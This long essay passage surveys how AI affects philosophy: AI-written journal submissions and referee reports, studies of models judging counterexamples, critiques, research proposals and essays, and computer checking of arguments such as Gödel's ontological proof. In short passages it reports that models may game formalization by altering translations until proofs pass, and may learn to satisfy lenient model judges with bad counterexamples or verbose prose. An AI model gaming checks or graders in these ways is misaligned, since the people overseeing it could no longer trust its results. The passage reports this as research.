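The AI-written papers that editors complain about are much worse than Goldstein's. Strohmaier writes that philosophy journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers "of dubious quality". Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes an editorial by Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, about a batch of more than nine papers with strong evidence of machine-generated content. "Nothing made much sense" in them, and the authors often gave false university affiliations. Schuklenk suspected that somebody was testing whether the journal could detect such papers.

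Editors can reject papers like these quickly. Competent papers that a referee only suspects of being AI-written are harder to handle. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees to collect a few suspicious passages, explain their suspicions, and write to the editor. It tells them not to use a detector, because uploading a manuscript may breach confidentiality and detectors seem to be of questionable accuracy. Noichl thinks the best detectors are now fairly reliable on long English texts. Confidentiality is still a reason not to use them. The AI policy of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS, 2026) forbids referees from sharing manuscripts with AI and mentions the detector Pangram by name. Referees therefore have to rely on their own judgment, although anyone can run a paper through a detector once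 it is published.

### Referee reports by AI

Models also write some of the referee reports. A philosophy PhD student in the United States told Daily Nous about a paper that a well-known journal had rejected after one referee suggested substantial revisions, with very detailed comments, and the other recommended rejection. The student was grateful for both reports but later became convinced that AI had written one of them, and a couple of detectors also flagged it. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) says that this was the first such complaint it had received from a philosopher, and so "almost certainly not the first time it has happened". It also cites a 2024 study that found models had written 7–17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science manuscripts.

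One complaint and a detector's result don't tell us how often philosophy referees use AI to write their reports. But the practice matters for judging AI-written papers, because a referee who hands the job to a model replaces an expert with a model judge. If model judges rate fluent writing highly, as one seems to have done with the literature reviews, a fluent AI-written paper might get a favourable report without any philosopher having thought it was good. *BJPS* says referees should never use AI to formulate a report, and strongly discourages them from using it even to polish one. This policy will be hard to enforce, since normally only the editors and the author see the report.

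### Why publication is weak evidence of quality

When a journal publishes a paper that a model helped to write, outsiders rarely know how much the model contributed. *BJPS* now asks authors to declare any use of AI and to give the tools, the dates and the exact wording of their prompts. From this record, a reader could work out whether the model supplied the main idea or only tidied the paragraphs. But the journal also warns that the more an author uses AI to generate arguments or examples, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. An author whose model supplied the main idea therefore has a strong reason to hide this, although *BJPS* may retract a paper if its author hid the use of AI.

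Such rules also affect which papers reach a referee. If editors reject openly AI-written papers because of their origin, as Schwitzgebel recommends in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), then a lack of published AI philosophy wouldn't show that models write badly. The published papers involving AI would mostly come from authors who used it lightly or concealed their use, and neither group of papers is a fair sample of what models can do.

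The evidence also leaves out rejected papers. Suppose journals published 20 papers this year that models had largely written. If 40 such papers had been submitted, the models would be doing far better than most philosophers. If 5,000 had been submitted, the 20 might just be the ones that got lenient referees. Noichl's method can't distinguish these cases because he could only examine published or posted papers.

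Lenient referees are easier to find when referees disagree, and there is good reason to expect philosophy referees to disagree. They have no official answers to mark against, and even the Thai bar examiners split sharply where their rules gave no guidance. Editors may also cause some of the disagreement deliberately, since some consider choosing referees who oppose the author's view.

An author can take advantage of this by trying again. Suppose each referee has a 40% chance of liking a mediocre paper, and a journal needs two favourable reports to accept it. If the referees judge independently, the paper has a 16% chance at any one journal and about a 58% chance of being accepted by one of the first five it tries. Human authors have always been able to do this, but they had to spend months writing each paper first, whereas a model can write another one the same afternoon.

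Journals could make their verdicts more informative by publishing how many submissions declared substantial AI use, how many of those went to referees, and what the referees recommended before anyone told them about the AI. The figures would miss authors who hide their use of AI, and a journal that rejects every declared paper at once would have no referee recommendations to report. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research* that the Sanders Foundation is bringing together the editors in chief of *Mind*, *Noûs*, *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and several other journals at New York University on April 3 and 4, 2027, to discuss a common response to AI. Kenny Easwaran, one of the judges of the essay competition, doubts that so large and varied a profession can or should coordinate, but publishing these figures would take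 much less agreement than a shared policy.

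## Judging single arguments and counterexamples, with people and models as judges

A referee who rejects a paper may have liked most of its arguments, and the verdict alone doesn't show which ones. Some researchers have therefore asked judges to assess smaller pieces of philosophy, such as a single objection or counterexample. A judge can assess dozens of these in a day, and when two judges disagree, it is easier to find out why. Language models can also judge them in bulk, so researchers can compare the models' verdicts with the experts'.

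### The counterexample game

In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back your debts. Socrates imagines a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and asks for it back after going mad. You owe your friend the weapon, but handing it over wouldn't be just, so the definition fails. Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game based on this method. One player proposes a definition, another finds a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition.

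In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models challenge and revise definitions. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "sandwich" and "to lie". One copy of a model then described a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. The instructions for revising ruled out changing the subject, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions. In some chains, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, played both sides for ten rounds. In others, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. Altogether, the models played 7,200 rounds.

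A counterexample is valid if it shows that the definition is too broad or too narrow. It is invalid if the definition already gives the right answer, or if the situation is too confusing or unrealistic to test the definition. Drucker, Mahowald (a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from Opus's early rounds without knowing which round each came from. Opus judged the same 60.

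One chain began with the definition that a game is an activity done for fun. The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who plays without enjoying it. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow, and all five people and Opus accepted the counterexample. The revised definition evidently required rules, because the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted this one too, but four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules was a game. The fifth found it plausible that it was.

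To support its verdict, Opus wrote that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as a game. The appeal to game theorists is weak, since they also call price wars games. The appeal to ordinary speakers is better, because people do talk about children playing games of make-believe. "Game" is also unusually hard to define. Ludwig Wittgenstein used it as his main example of a concept whose instances have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. But if the four people were right, the definition didn't need the next repair.

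### Why the model accepted twice as many

Across the 60 counterexamples, the people accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. The five people gave 300 verdicts between them. Setting each one beside Opus's verdict on the same counterexample gives these totals:

| | Person accepted | Person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

The person agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. Opus could therefore save experts some work by rejecting bad counterexamples, but they would still have to check the ones it accepted.

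The people often disagreed with one another as well. Under one definition, to accuse someone is to say they did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people thought this showed a flaw in the definition. A fourth thought the mother was making an accusation, as the definition implied, and the fifth thought the definition was ambiguous. Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples.

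Drucker and Mahowald corrected these figures for chance with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as the alpha used for the Thai bar examiners. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of experts, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and individual experts. By this measure, Opus agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

The way kappa is calculated explains how that result fits with the table. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each judge says yes. Two judges who each accept 32% of items at random will agree about 56% of the time, while a judge who accepts 32% and one who accepts 60% will agree only about 46% of the time. The same observed agreement therefore produces a higher kappa for a strict judge and a lenient one than for two strict judges. Opus and the experts had similar views about which counterexamples were better, but Opus had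 a much lower standard for calling one valid. Anyone who reports only kappa for a model judge may miss this difference.

### Longer definitions that were no better

Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy on a five-point scale rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. Its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. By Opus's lenient standard, 48% of the first counterexamples were valid but only 9% of the last ones.

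The accuracy ratings did not keep rising, as they should have if that fall meant the definitions were nearly perfect and had few counterexamples left to find. Instead, the models tended to respond to each counterexample by adding another special case, although they were instructed not to just list exceptions. In some definitions, they repeatedly added and removed the same requirement. In a typical chain about the word "expert", they added and removed the requirement that an expert understands principles, and doesn't merely know facts, about four times in ten rounds.

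Bad counterexamples probably caused some of the trouble. If the experts were right, about two-thirds of Opus's early counterexamples pointed to flaws that didn't exist, and the next model had to repair the definition anyway. A human player could refuse to repair it and tell the attacker that the counterexample doesn't work. Letting the models do the same would be an easy change, but it would help only if they could recognize bad counterexamples.

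Drucker and Mahowald didn't test people under the same conditions, so people might also produce bloated definitions after 50 rounds without a break. Philosophers have taken decades to improve their accounts of concepts such as causation. The models in the experiment are also at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Rating an argument without settling the debate

Philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true may still agree that a particular objection to it is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) relied on this idea, which resembles Pryor's claim about grading student papers, in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some,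 for a total of 1,458 ratings. The dataset dates from September 2025 but appeared online in July 2026.

The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much it would damage the position if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the damage to the position as a whole, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes about a quarter of it. Appeals to authority earn nothing for strength, so a critique of dualism that only points out that most philosophers reject it scores zero on that scale. The other scales are correctness, clarity, dead weight (material that adds nothing to the argument), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an overall score.

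One of the texts tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that the second premise, that all of her beliefs are true, implies the moral claim that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

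Claude Opus 4 gave the wrong critique 0.9. In its reasoning, it noted that the first premise describes a belief, which defeats the critique, but then decided that the belief's content brought in an "ought" anyway and called this a well-known fallacy. The critique resembles a standard objection to such arguments, and Opus 4 seems to have recognised the objection without checking whether it applied. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that showing models a few worked examples prevented some of these mistakes.

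### How closely the raters agreed

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues calculated a weighted average of the gaps between two raters' scores, so identical ratings give 0. They compared three of the other raters with Cooper's first ratings, and did the same for GPT-5, the best model they tested:

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's gap from Cooper | GPT-5's gap from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
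| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The people's judgments were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, though not hugely. When a larger group of raters spent seven or eight hours discussing 52 critiques, they settled most of their big disagreements, many of which had come from reading a text differently. The raters also largely agreed on how strong one critique was, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

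Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters differed over how compelling the comparison was, and a more detailed marking scheme wouldn't have done much to resolve that.

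These raters had worked together on the scoring rules, so philosophers in general would probably agree with each other less. The raters weren't told who wrote each critique, but they could often tell when a model had. Most of the model-written critiques were weak, while nearly all the long ones written by the researchers were strong. A model judge could therefore do fairly well just by recognising the style.

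To rank the models, Cooper and colleagues used a simpler test of whether a model could tell which of two critiques of the same text was better. Mistakes on clear cases carried larger penalties. GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and two small models did no better. Newer and larger models usually ranked higher.

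The researchers have since expanded the dataset to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, which publishes the results, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge is expected to score only about 85. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that the best models still scored well below this limit but had improved steadily since late 2024. They loosely estimated that scores would approach it in about a year.

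### Can models replace expert judges?

If models could judge philosophy as well as experts, researchers could grade thousands of essays quickly. Cooper and colleagues already have one model write a new critique of a text and a second model rate it. They give the second model the scoring rules and three expert-rated critiques of the same text as examples. They say this produces fairly accurate ratings, but experts still have to rate the three examples.

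Models have done worse at judging whole research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and whose scores the researchers felt strongly about. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

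A model that guessed on every pair would have about a 4% chance of doing that well, but if 20 models guessed, at least one of them would probably do so. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which is better evidence that it wasn't guessing. Nearly all the other models that Baig and colleagues tested scored close enough to chance to have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at practical tasks. The test's 92 pairs are too few to show reliably which models are the better judges.

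The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers could talk to one another before settling on their scores. They agreed 53% of the time before discussion, and afterwards they agreed 68% of the time on the proposals they felt strongly about. Some had misread a proposal the first time. Several copies of a model could also discuss each pair and revise their scores, but they may all misread a proposal in the same way.

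Models do better when one proposal contains a definite mistake. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with a flaw in the method. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder version in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. The researchers estimate that 14% of the pairs are faulty, so even a perfect judge might score below 100%. The models' verdicts depended heavily on which version came first, and the models favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia was similar, since the bad critique looked like a familiar good one.

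### Marks that drift to the middle

Researchers led by the University of Cambridge compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with university markers on 761 psychology essays. Such essays have no single correct answer but still need good evidence and reasoning. According to the university's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the models matched the degree class given by human markers, such as a first or an upper second, between 35% and 65% of the time. They did best on Cambridge's own essays, probably because those had the narrowest range of marks.

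All three models gave middling marks too often. On average, they gave several points less to an essay that a person had marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. They also gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, even though these features often have little to do with academic quality.

Some drift towards the middle would happen with any second marker. Human marks depend partly on luck, so the essays marked at 75 include some that were lucky, and another person would probably mark those lower. Comparing the models with a second person who marked the essays independently would show how much of the drift is specific to the models. Hedging may also explain some of it. A judge who often can't tell a good essay from a bad one will make smaller errors by marking everything near the average, but those marks are useless for finding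 the best essay in a philosophy competition.

The models' marks were also much closer to one another than to the human markers' marks. A university that replaced its second marker with a second model would see fewer disagreements, but its marks wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

To get more varied judgments, one model could play a panel of philosophers, answering first as a Kantian and then as a utilitarian, but this panel might disagree less than a real one. Shi and Haupt, in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well seven models could imitate 277 professional philosophers, using the philosophers' profiles on the website PhilPeople. The models' answers systematically showed less disagreement than the philosophers' own. The study covered opinions rather than marks for essays, but simulated judges might likewise give much the same mark to an original essay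 that would divide real philosophers.

### Judges that train better judges

All of these tests compare models with human experts, so they can't show whether a model has become a better judge than the experts. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an August 2026 guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, discusses two ways to get past this limit. The essay gives a chance of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

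The first plan is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. Once the AIs are somewhat better than the philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The plan assumes that, at every step, judges can recognise better philosophy than they could write themselves. Bentham's Bulldog points out that recognising Derek Parfit's philosophy as very good is easier than doing philosophy as well as he did.

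The counterexample game gives this premise some support. Opus judged counterexamples written by copies of itself and rejected 40% of them, and the experts usually agreed with those rejections. If Opus wrote 100 counterexamples, a typical expert would accept about 32. If Opus then removed the ones it thought invalid, about 60 would remain, and the expert would accept 28 of those. The share the expert accepts would therefore rise from 32% to 47%.

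Training a model to satisfy this judge would be more worrying. The model could learn to write better counterexamples, but learning to write more of the bad ones that the judge accepts might well be easier. Similarly, if the Cambridge models graded philosophy and developers trained new models on their marks, the new models could do well by writing longer sentences and using more unusual words. They might then pass on the same preferences when they graded the next generation. Experts could catch this by rating a random sample of each generation's work, but only until the work became too difficult for them to judge.

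Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might fail in other ways. At some level, the ability to recognise good philosophy might no longer exceed the ability to write it. Skilled reasoning might also not lead to a single answer, so an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian would be equally good philosophers and would never agree. One proposed safeguard is to train several AIs and trust them where they converge. Their agreement would be good evidence if they made independent mistakes. But the models in the Cambridge study agreed with one another and departed from the human markers in the same directions, so they shared at least some mistakes.

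### Trusting whatever works on checkable questions

Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, tries to avoid relying on philosophical judges. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, such as by giving more weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the ones that did best philosophical questions.

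This requires that the best ways of reasoning about checkable questions also be the best ways of reasoning about uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog argues that something like this has already happened in people. Correct views about the philosophy of time didn't help our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they evolved a general ability to reason that we can use to think about it. People also seem to know many things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after moving too far away for anyone to see.

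Current models provide mixed evidence for Shulman's plan. Models that are better in general are usually better at rating philosophical critiques, which favours the plan. But that mostly shows that strong models outperform weak ones at many tasks, whereas the plan requires comparing ways of reasoning among AIs that are all very capable. Cooper and colleagues ran a closer test by comparing the same models with and without their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The mode made little difference overall. It reduced Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefits don't carry over to philosophical arguments.

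AI research shows a similar gap. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems whose results could be scored. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments that matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing power. On TASTE, where the researchers' opinions were the only standard, Opus 5 scored near chance. The comparison is limited evidence because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that excellent results on checkable research don't guarantee agreement with experts about research that is hard to check.

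The plan would also have trouble if two ways of reasoning did equally well on every checkable question. Suppose one AI gives up a moral principle whenever it conflicts with a strong intuition about a particular case, while another keeps the principle and rejects the intuition. They could prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, but disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save five. More tests in mathematics wouldn't help the developers choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog has a related worry that good reasoning in ethics may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. He suggests combining the views of several of the best AIs. This would be less likely to reproduce the quirks of any one AI, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each one's views.

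### A weak checker for a strong prover

In mathematics, a very limited judge can check the work of a much stronger prover. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 and 97 work. Similarly, Lean's kernel could check a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture even though it couldn't find one. A stronger model may find a longer and stranger proof, but it has to write the proof in steps of the same kind, so the kernel doesn't have to become more capable as the models do.

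Breaking philosophy into small pieces doesn't have this effect. The bad critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia is only two sentences long, and Opus 4 misjudged it despite having correctly described the premise in question. Someone who judges a critique has to work out what it means, whether it is true and how much it matters to the argument, and each of these can be difficult even when the critique is short.

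## Checking philosophical arguments by computer

A program can check the logic of a philosophical argument, but not whether its premises are true. The best-documented attempt began in 2013, when Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God into a formal language and ran it through several programs. Some were theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying rules of logic, others were proof assistants similar to Lean, and none were language models.

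### Gödel's argument

In 1970 Gödel showed the logician Dana Scott a brief sketch of his ontological argument and asked him to keep it confidential. Scott soon discussed a slightly modified version in a seminar, and word spread quickly. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) report in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Scott is still embarrassed about it.

The argument is an ontological one, which means that it tries to prove God's existence from concepts alone. Its only undefined term is "positive property", which is roughly a property that a perfect being should have. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if every essence of it must have an instance. Scott's version then needs five axioms, given here in the order used by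 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*:

1. Either a property or its negation is positive, but never both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first step is to show that a God-like being is possible. Suppose some positive property were impossible, like being a round square. An impossible property implies every other property, because nothing could have it and lack the other. It would therefore imply its own negation, which would be positive by axiom 2, but axiom 1 forbids a property and its negation to both be positive. So every positive property could have an instance, and by axiom 3 there could be a God-like being.

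The second step is to show that if there is a God-like being, there must be one. Such a being has only positive properties, because if it had any other, the negation would be positive and it would have that too, which is a contradiction. By axiom 4, those properties are positive in every possible situation, so any God-like being must have them all, which makes being God-like its essence. By axiom 5, it exists necessarily, so there must be something with that essence. The two steps together imply that it is possible that there must be a God-like being. Gödel used a modal logic (a logic of possibility and necessity) in which whatever is possibly necessary is true, so there is a God-like being, and there must be one.

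### What the programs found

The provers derived every theorem in Scott's version from the axioms. They also showed that the argument works in KB, a weaker modal logic than philosophers had usually assumed, so a critic can't avoid the conclusion just by rejecting the stronger logic. Nitpick, a program that searches for small imaginary worlds in which given statements are all true, found one for Scott's axioms, so they don't contradict one another.

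Gödel's own axioms contradict each other. His 1970 manuscript defined an essence of a thing as a property that implies all the thing's other properties, but did not require the thing to have that property. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so that property implies every property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. A thing has necessary existence only if all its essences must have instances. Being different from itself can't have an instance, so nothing could have necessary existence. But axiom 5 says that necessary existence is positive, and the first step of the argument showed that every positive property could have an instance.

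Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. According to *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, by Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, nobody noticed the inconsistency from the early 1970s until a theorem prover called Leo-II found it in 2013. Benzmüller and Scott give some credit to the philosopher Robert Adams, who had noticed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, with undesirable consequences, though he didn't call the axioms inconsistent. Leo-II's refutation took a long time to understand, although the contradiction can be explained in a paragraph.

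The provers also confirmed that Scott's axioms make every truth necessary, as the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had pointed out in the 1980s. Philosophers call this consequence modal collapse. Suppose it is raining in Oslo. Then a God-like being has the property of existing while it rains in Oslo. Being God-like necessarily implies all of that being's properties, including this one, and there must be a God-like being, so it must be raining in Oslo. The same reasoning applies to any other truth, so nothing could have been different.

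Many philosophers regard the modal collapse as a good reason to reject Gödel's axioms. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting changed the argument to avoid the collapse, and Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2019), in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, confirmed by computer that both changes avoid it. But Benzmüller and Scott think that Gödel probably wanted the collapse. If so, he and his critics would agree about what the axioms imply but disagree about whether the collapse is a discovery or a refutation.

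### What a valid argument leaves open

None of this shows that the axioms are true. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote that discussing them critically "remains a human responsibility". Nitpick showed that a corrected version of Gödel's own axioms is consistent by finding a possible world where they hold. That world contains only one thing, which is God-like. Nobody thinks the actual world is like that, so the result is little evidence that the axioms are true.

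However, computers can make it easier to see what an argument assumes. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an overview of Benzmüller's work, describes a much shorter version that he found by experimenting with the provers. It has three axioms: a property that nothing has isn't positive, any property that a positive one implies is positive, and being God-like is positive. If nothing had a given positive property, that property would imply one that nothing has, which would then be positive, contradicting the first axiom. So every positive property belongs to something, and since being God-like is positive, something is God-like.

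In this version, if a property is positive, something has it. Anyone who added the assumption that being a perfect island is positive could prove that there is a perfect island, and also that God is one, since a God-like being has every positive property. A defender would reply that being an island isn't positive. That is reasonable, but the defender then needs a way to tell which properties are positive without first knowing which have instances, and Gödel said little about how to do this.

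Communications of the ACM reports that the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta used the program Prover9 to check an ontological argument by Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian. The program confirmed that the argument was valid and greatly reduced the number of premises it needed, so critics have fewer to examine.

### Two opposed arguments that both pass

The same thing happens in ordinary philosophical disputes. Sceptics about knowledge sometimes imagine a brain in a vat that receives false experiences of a normal life. A sceptic might argue:

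1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. If I know that I am not a brain in a vat, then I have evidence that rules it out.
3. I have no evidence that rules it out.

Therefore I don't know that I have hands.

An opponent, following the philosopher G. E. Moore, finds it obvious that he knows he has hands. He keeps the first two premises, replaces the third with "I know that I have hands", and concludes that he does have evidence that rules out being a brain in a vat. In Lean, with K for knowing about the hands, V for knowing about the vat and E for having the evidence, the two arguments are:

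```
theorem sceptic (K V E : Prop)
    (p1 : K → V) (p2 : V → E) (p3 : ¬E) : ¬K :=
  fun k => p3 (p2 (p1 k))

theorem opponent (K V E : Prop)
    (p1 : K → V) (p2 : V → E) (k : K) : E :=
  p2 (p1 k)
```

Lean can accept both without contradiction because each theorem only establishes what follows if its premises are true. Together they show that the sceptic's three premises and a person's claim to know that they have hands can't all be true. The sceptic rejects the claim to know, and the opponent rejects premise 3. Other philosophers reject premise 1 or premise 2, and Lean would accept their arguments too.

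The check is still useful because someone who is sure that they have hands might suspect a trick in the sceptic's logic, and Lean shows that there isn't one. That person and the sceptic can then discuss whether ordinary experience counts as evidence against being a brain in a vat, a question that a faster computer or a better theorem prover won't answer.

The software that catches extra axioms in mathematical proofs is less useful for philosophical arguments. A philosopher has to add the disputed premises by hand, so the software can list them but can't determine which ones are acceptable.

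### One sentence, two translations

The word "know" might also change its meaning between premises, as "person" does in Pryor's example. For instance, premise 2 might use a stricter standard for knowledge than premise 1. Lean treats every V as the same claim, so the English argument could be invalid even though its translation is valid.

A recent dispute about Gödel's argument shows how much can depend on this. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes claimed in 2026 that the modal collapse is unavoidable in any argument that describes the positive properties as, roughly, a complete and consistent set containing exactly the properties God has. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, showed that the claim is false on one reading and true on another.

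On the first reading, different properties can be positive in different possible worlds. Benzmüller described two worlds that contain the same God-like being. Suppose it rains in only one of them, and the positive properties in each world are exactly the ones the being has there. Existing while it rains is then positive only in the rainy world. The description fits both worlds, but the rain isn't necessary, so there is no collapse.

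On the second reading, the same properties must be positive in every world. If existing while it rains is positive in the rainy world, it must also be positive in the dry one. The being would then have to exist while it rains in a world where it is dry, which is impossible. So either it rains in both worlds or in neither, and the same is true of every other fact. The proof assistant Isabelle accepted proofs of both results. Benzmüller says the remaining disagreement is about whether the description requires the same properties to be positive in every world, and he grants that the second reading is a natural interpretation of what Odifreddi and Gomes wrote.

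He found a smaller ambiguity in a premise that Odifreddi and Gomes said follows from the axioms. The premise is that if two properties have the same instances, either both are positive or neither is. "The same instances" could mean the same actual instances or the same instances in every possible situation. If Anna is both the tallest and the oldest person in a room, "tallest" and "oldest" have the same actual instance, but they could have had different ones. On the first reading, the premise doesn't follow from the axioms they cited, because neither of these properties necessarily implies the other. On the second reading, it does follow, because each property necessarily implies the other and axiom 2 applies. Their proof works on either reading, because it needs the premise only for two properties that nothing could ever have.

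Translators also have to choose a logic, and some of the choices are easy to miss. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) gives the example of defining 1/0 as 0, a common convention in libraries of formal mathematics. This simplifies some proofs, but it also lets users prove that there is one thing that every number divided by zero equals. The paper accepts such conventions as long as users can see and change them. Lean's library Mathlib also assumes that every statement is either true or false. Some philosophers deny this, so checking their arguments with Mathlib's logic would assume something they reject. Benzmüller and colleagues therefore define other logics inside a standard one, so that users can change the logic and see whether a theorem can still be proved.

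Language models could translate the arguments, but someone would then have to check the translations. A model that has to both translate an argument and prove its conclusion might change the translation until the proof works. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes a method that separates the two tasks. The model first translates the premises and conclusion into Lean without trying to predict whether the conclusion follows, and then has to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. This removes one reason for the model to mistranslate, but the translation can still be wrong. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) calls automating the comparison of meanings "a fundamental challenge".

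### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system in which computer checking is one part of a larger record of philosophical arguments. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) calls the goal "philosophy on demand". He imagines an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped to design its own safety tests. The company would ask Pensatura and get a well-argued answer in time to use it. The working prototype so far covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

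For each argument, Pensatura records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Other arguments can support or attack this claim. The prototype uses Lean to check formalised arguments and also has a way of assigning probabilities.

Recording the support separately is a good idea because many philosophical arguments aren't meant to be valid. The argument about poverty and freedom that divided Cooper and colleagues' raters relied on a comparison with people who have no legs. Anyone can make it valid by adding the premise "if the comparison holds, then poverty reduces freedom". Lean would accept the result, but the whole disagreement would now be about the added premise and whether the comparison holds. A record that marks this step as disputed is more useful than a certificate of validity.

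Checking probabilities by computer has a similar limit. If three premises are independent and each is 80% likely, there is about a 51% chance that all three are true. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least that likely, since it could be true even if a premise is false. An opponent who gives one premise only a 30% chance, but agrees about the other two, gets 19% for all three. Both calculations are correct, and a program that checks them can't determine which estimate of the premise is better.

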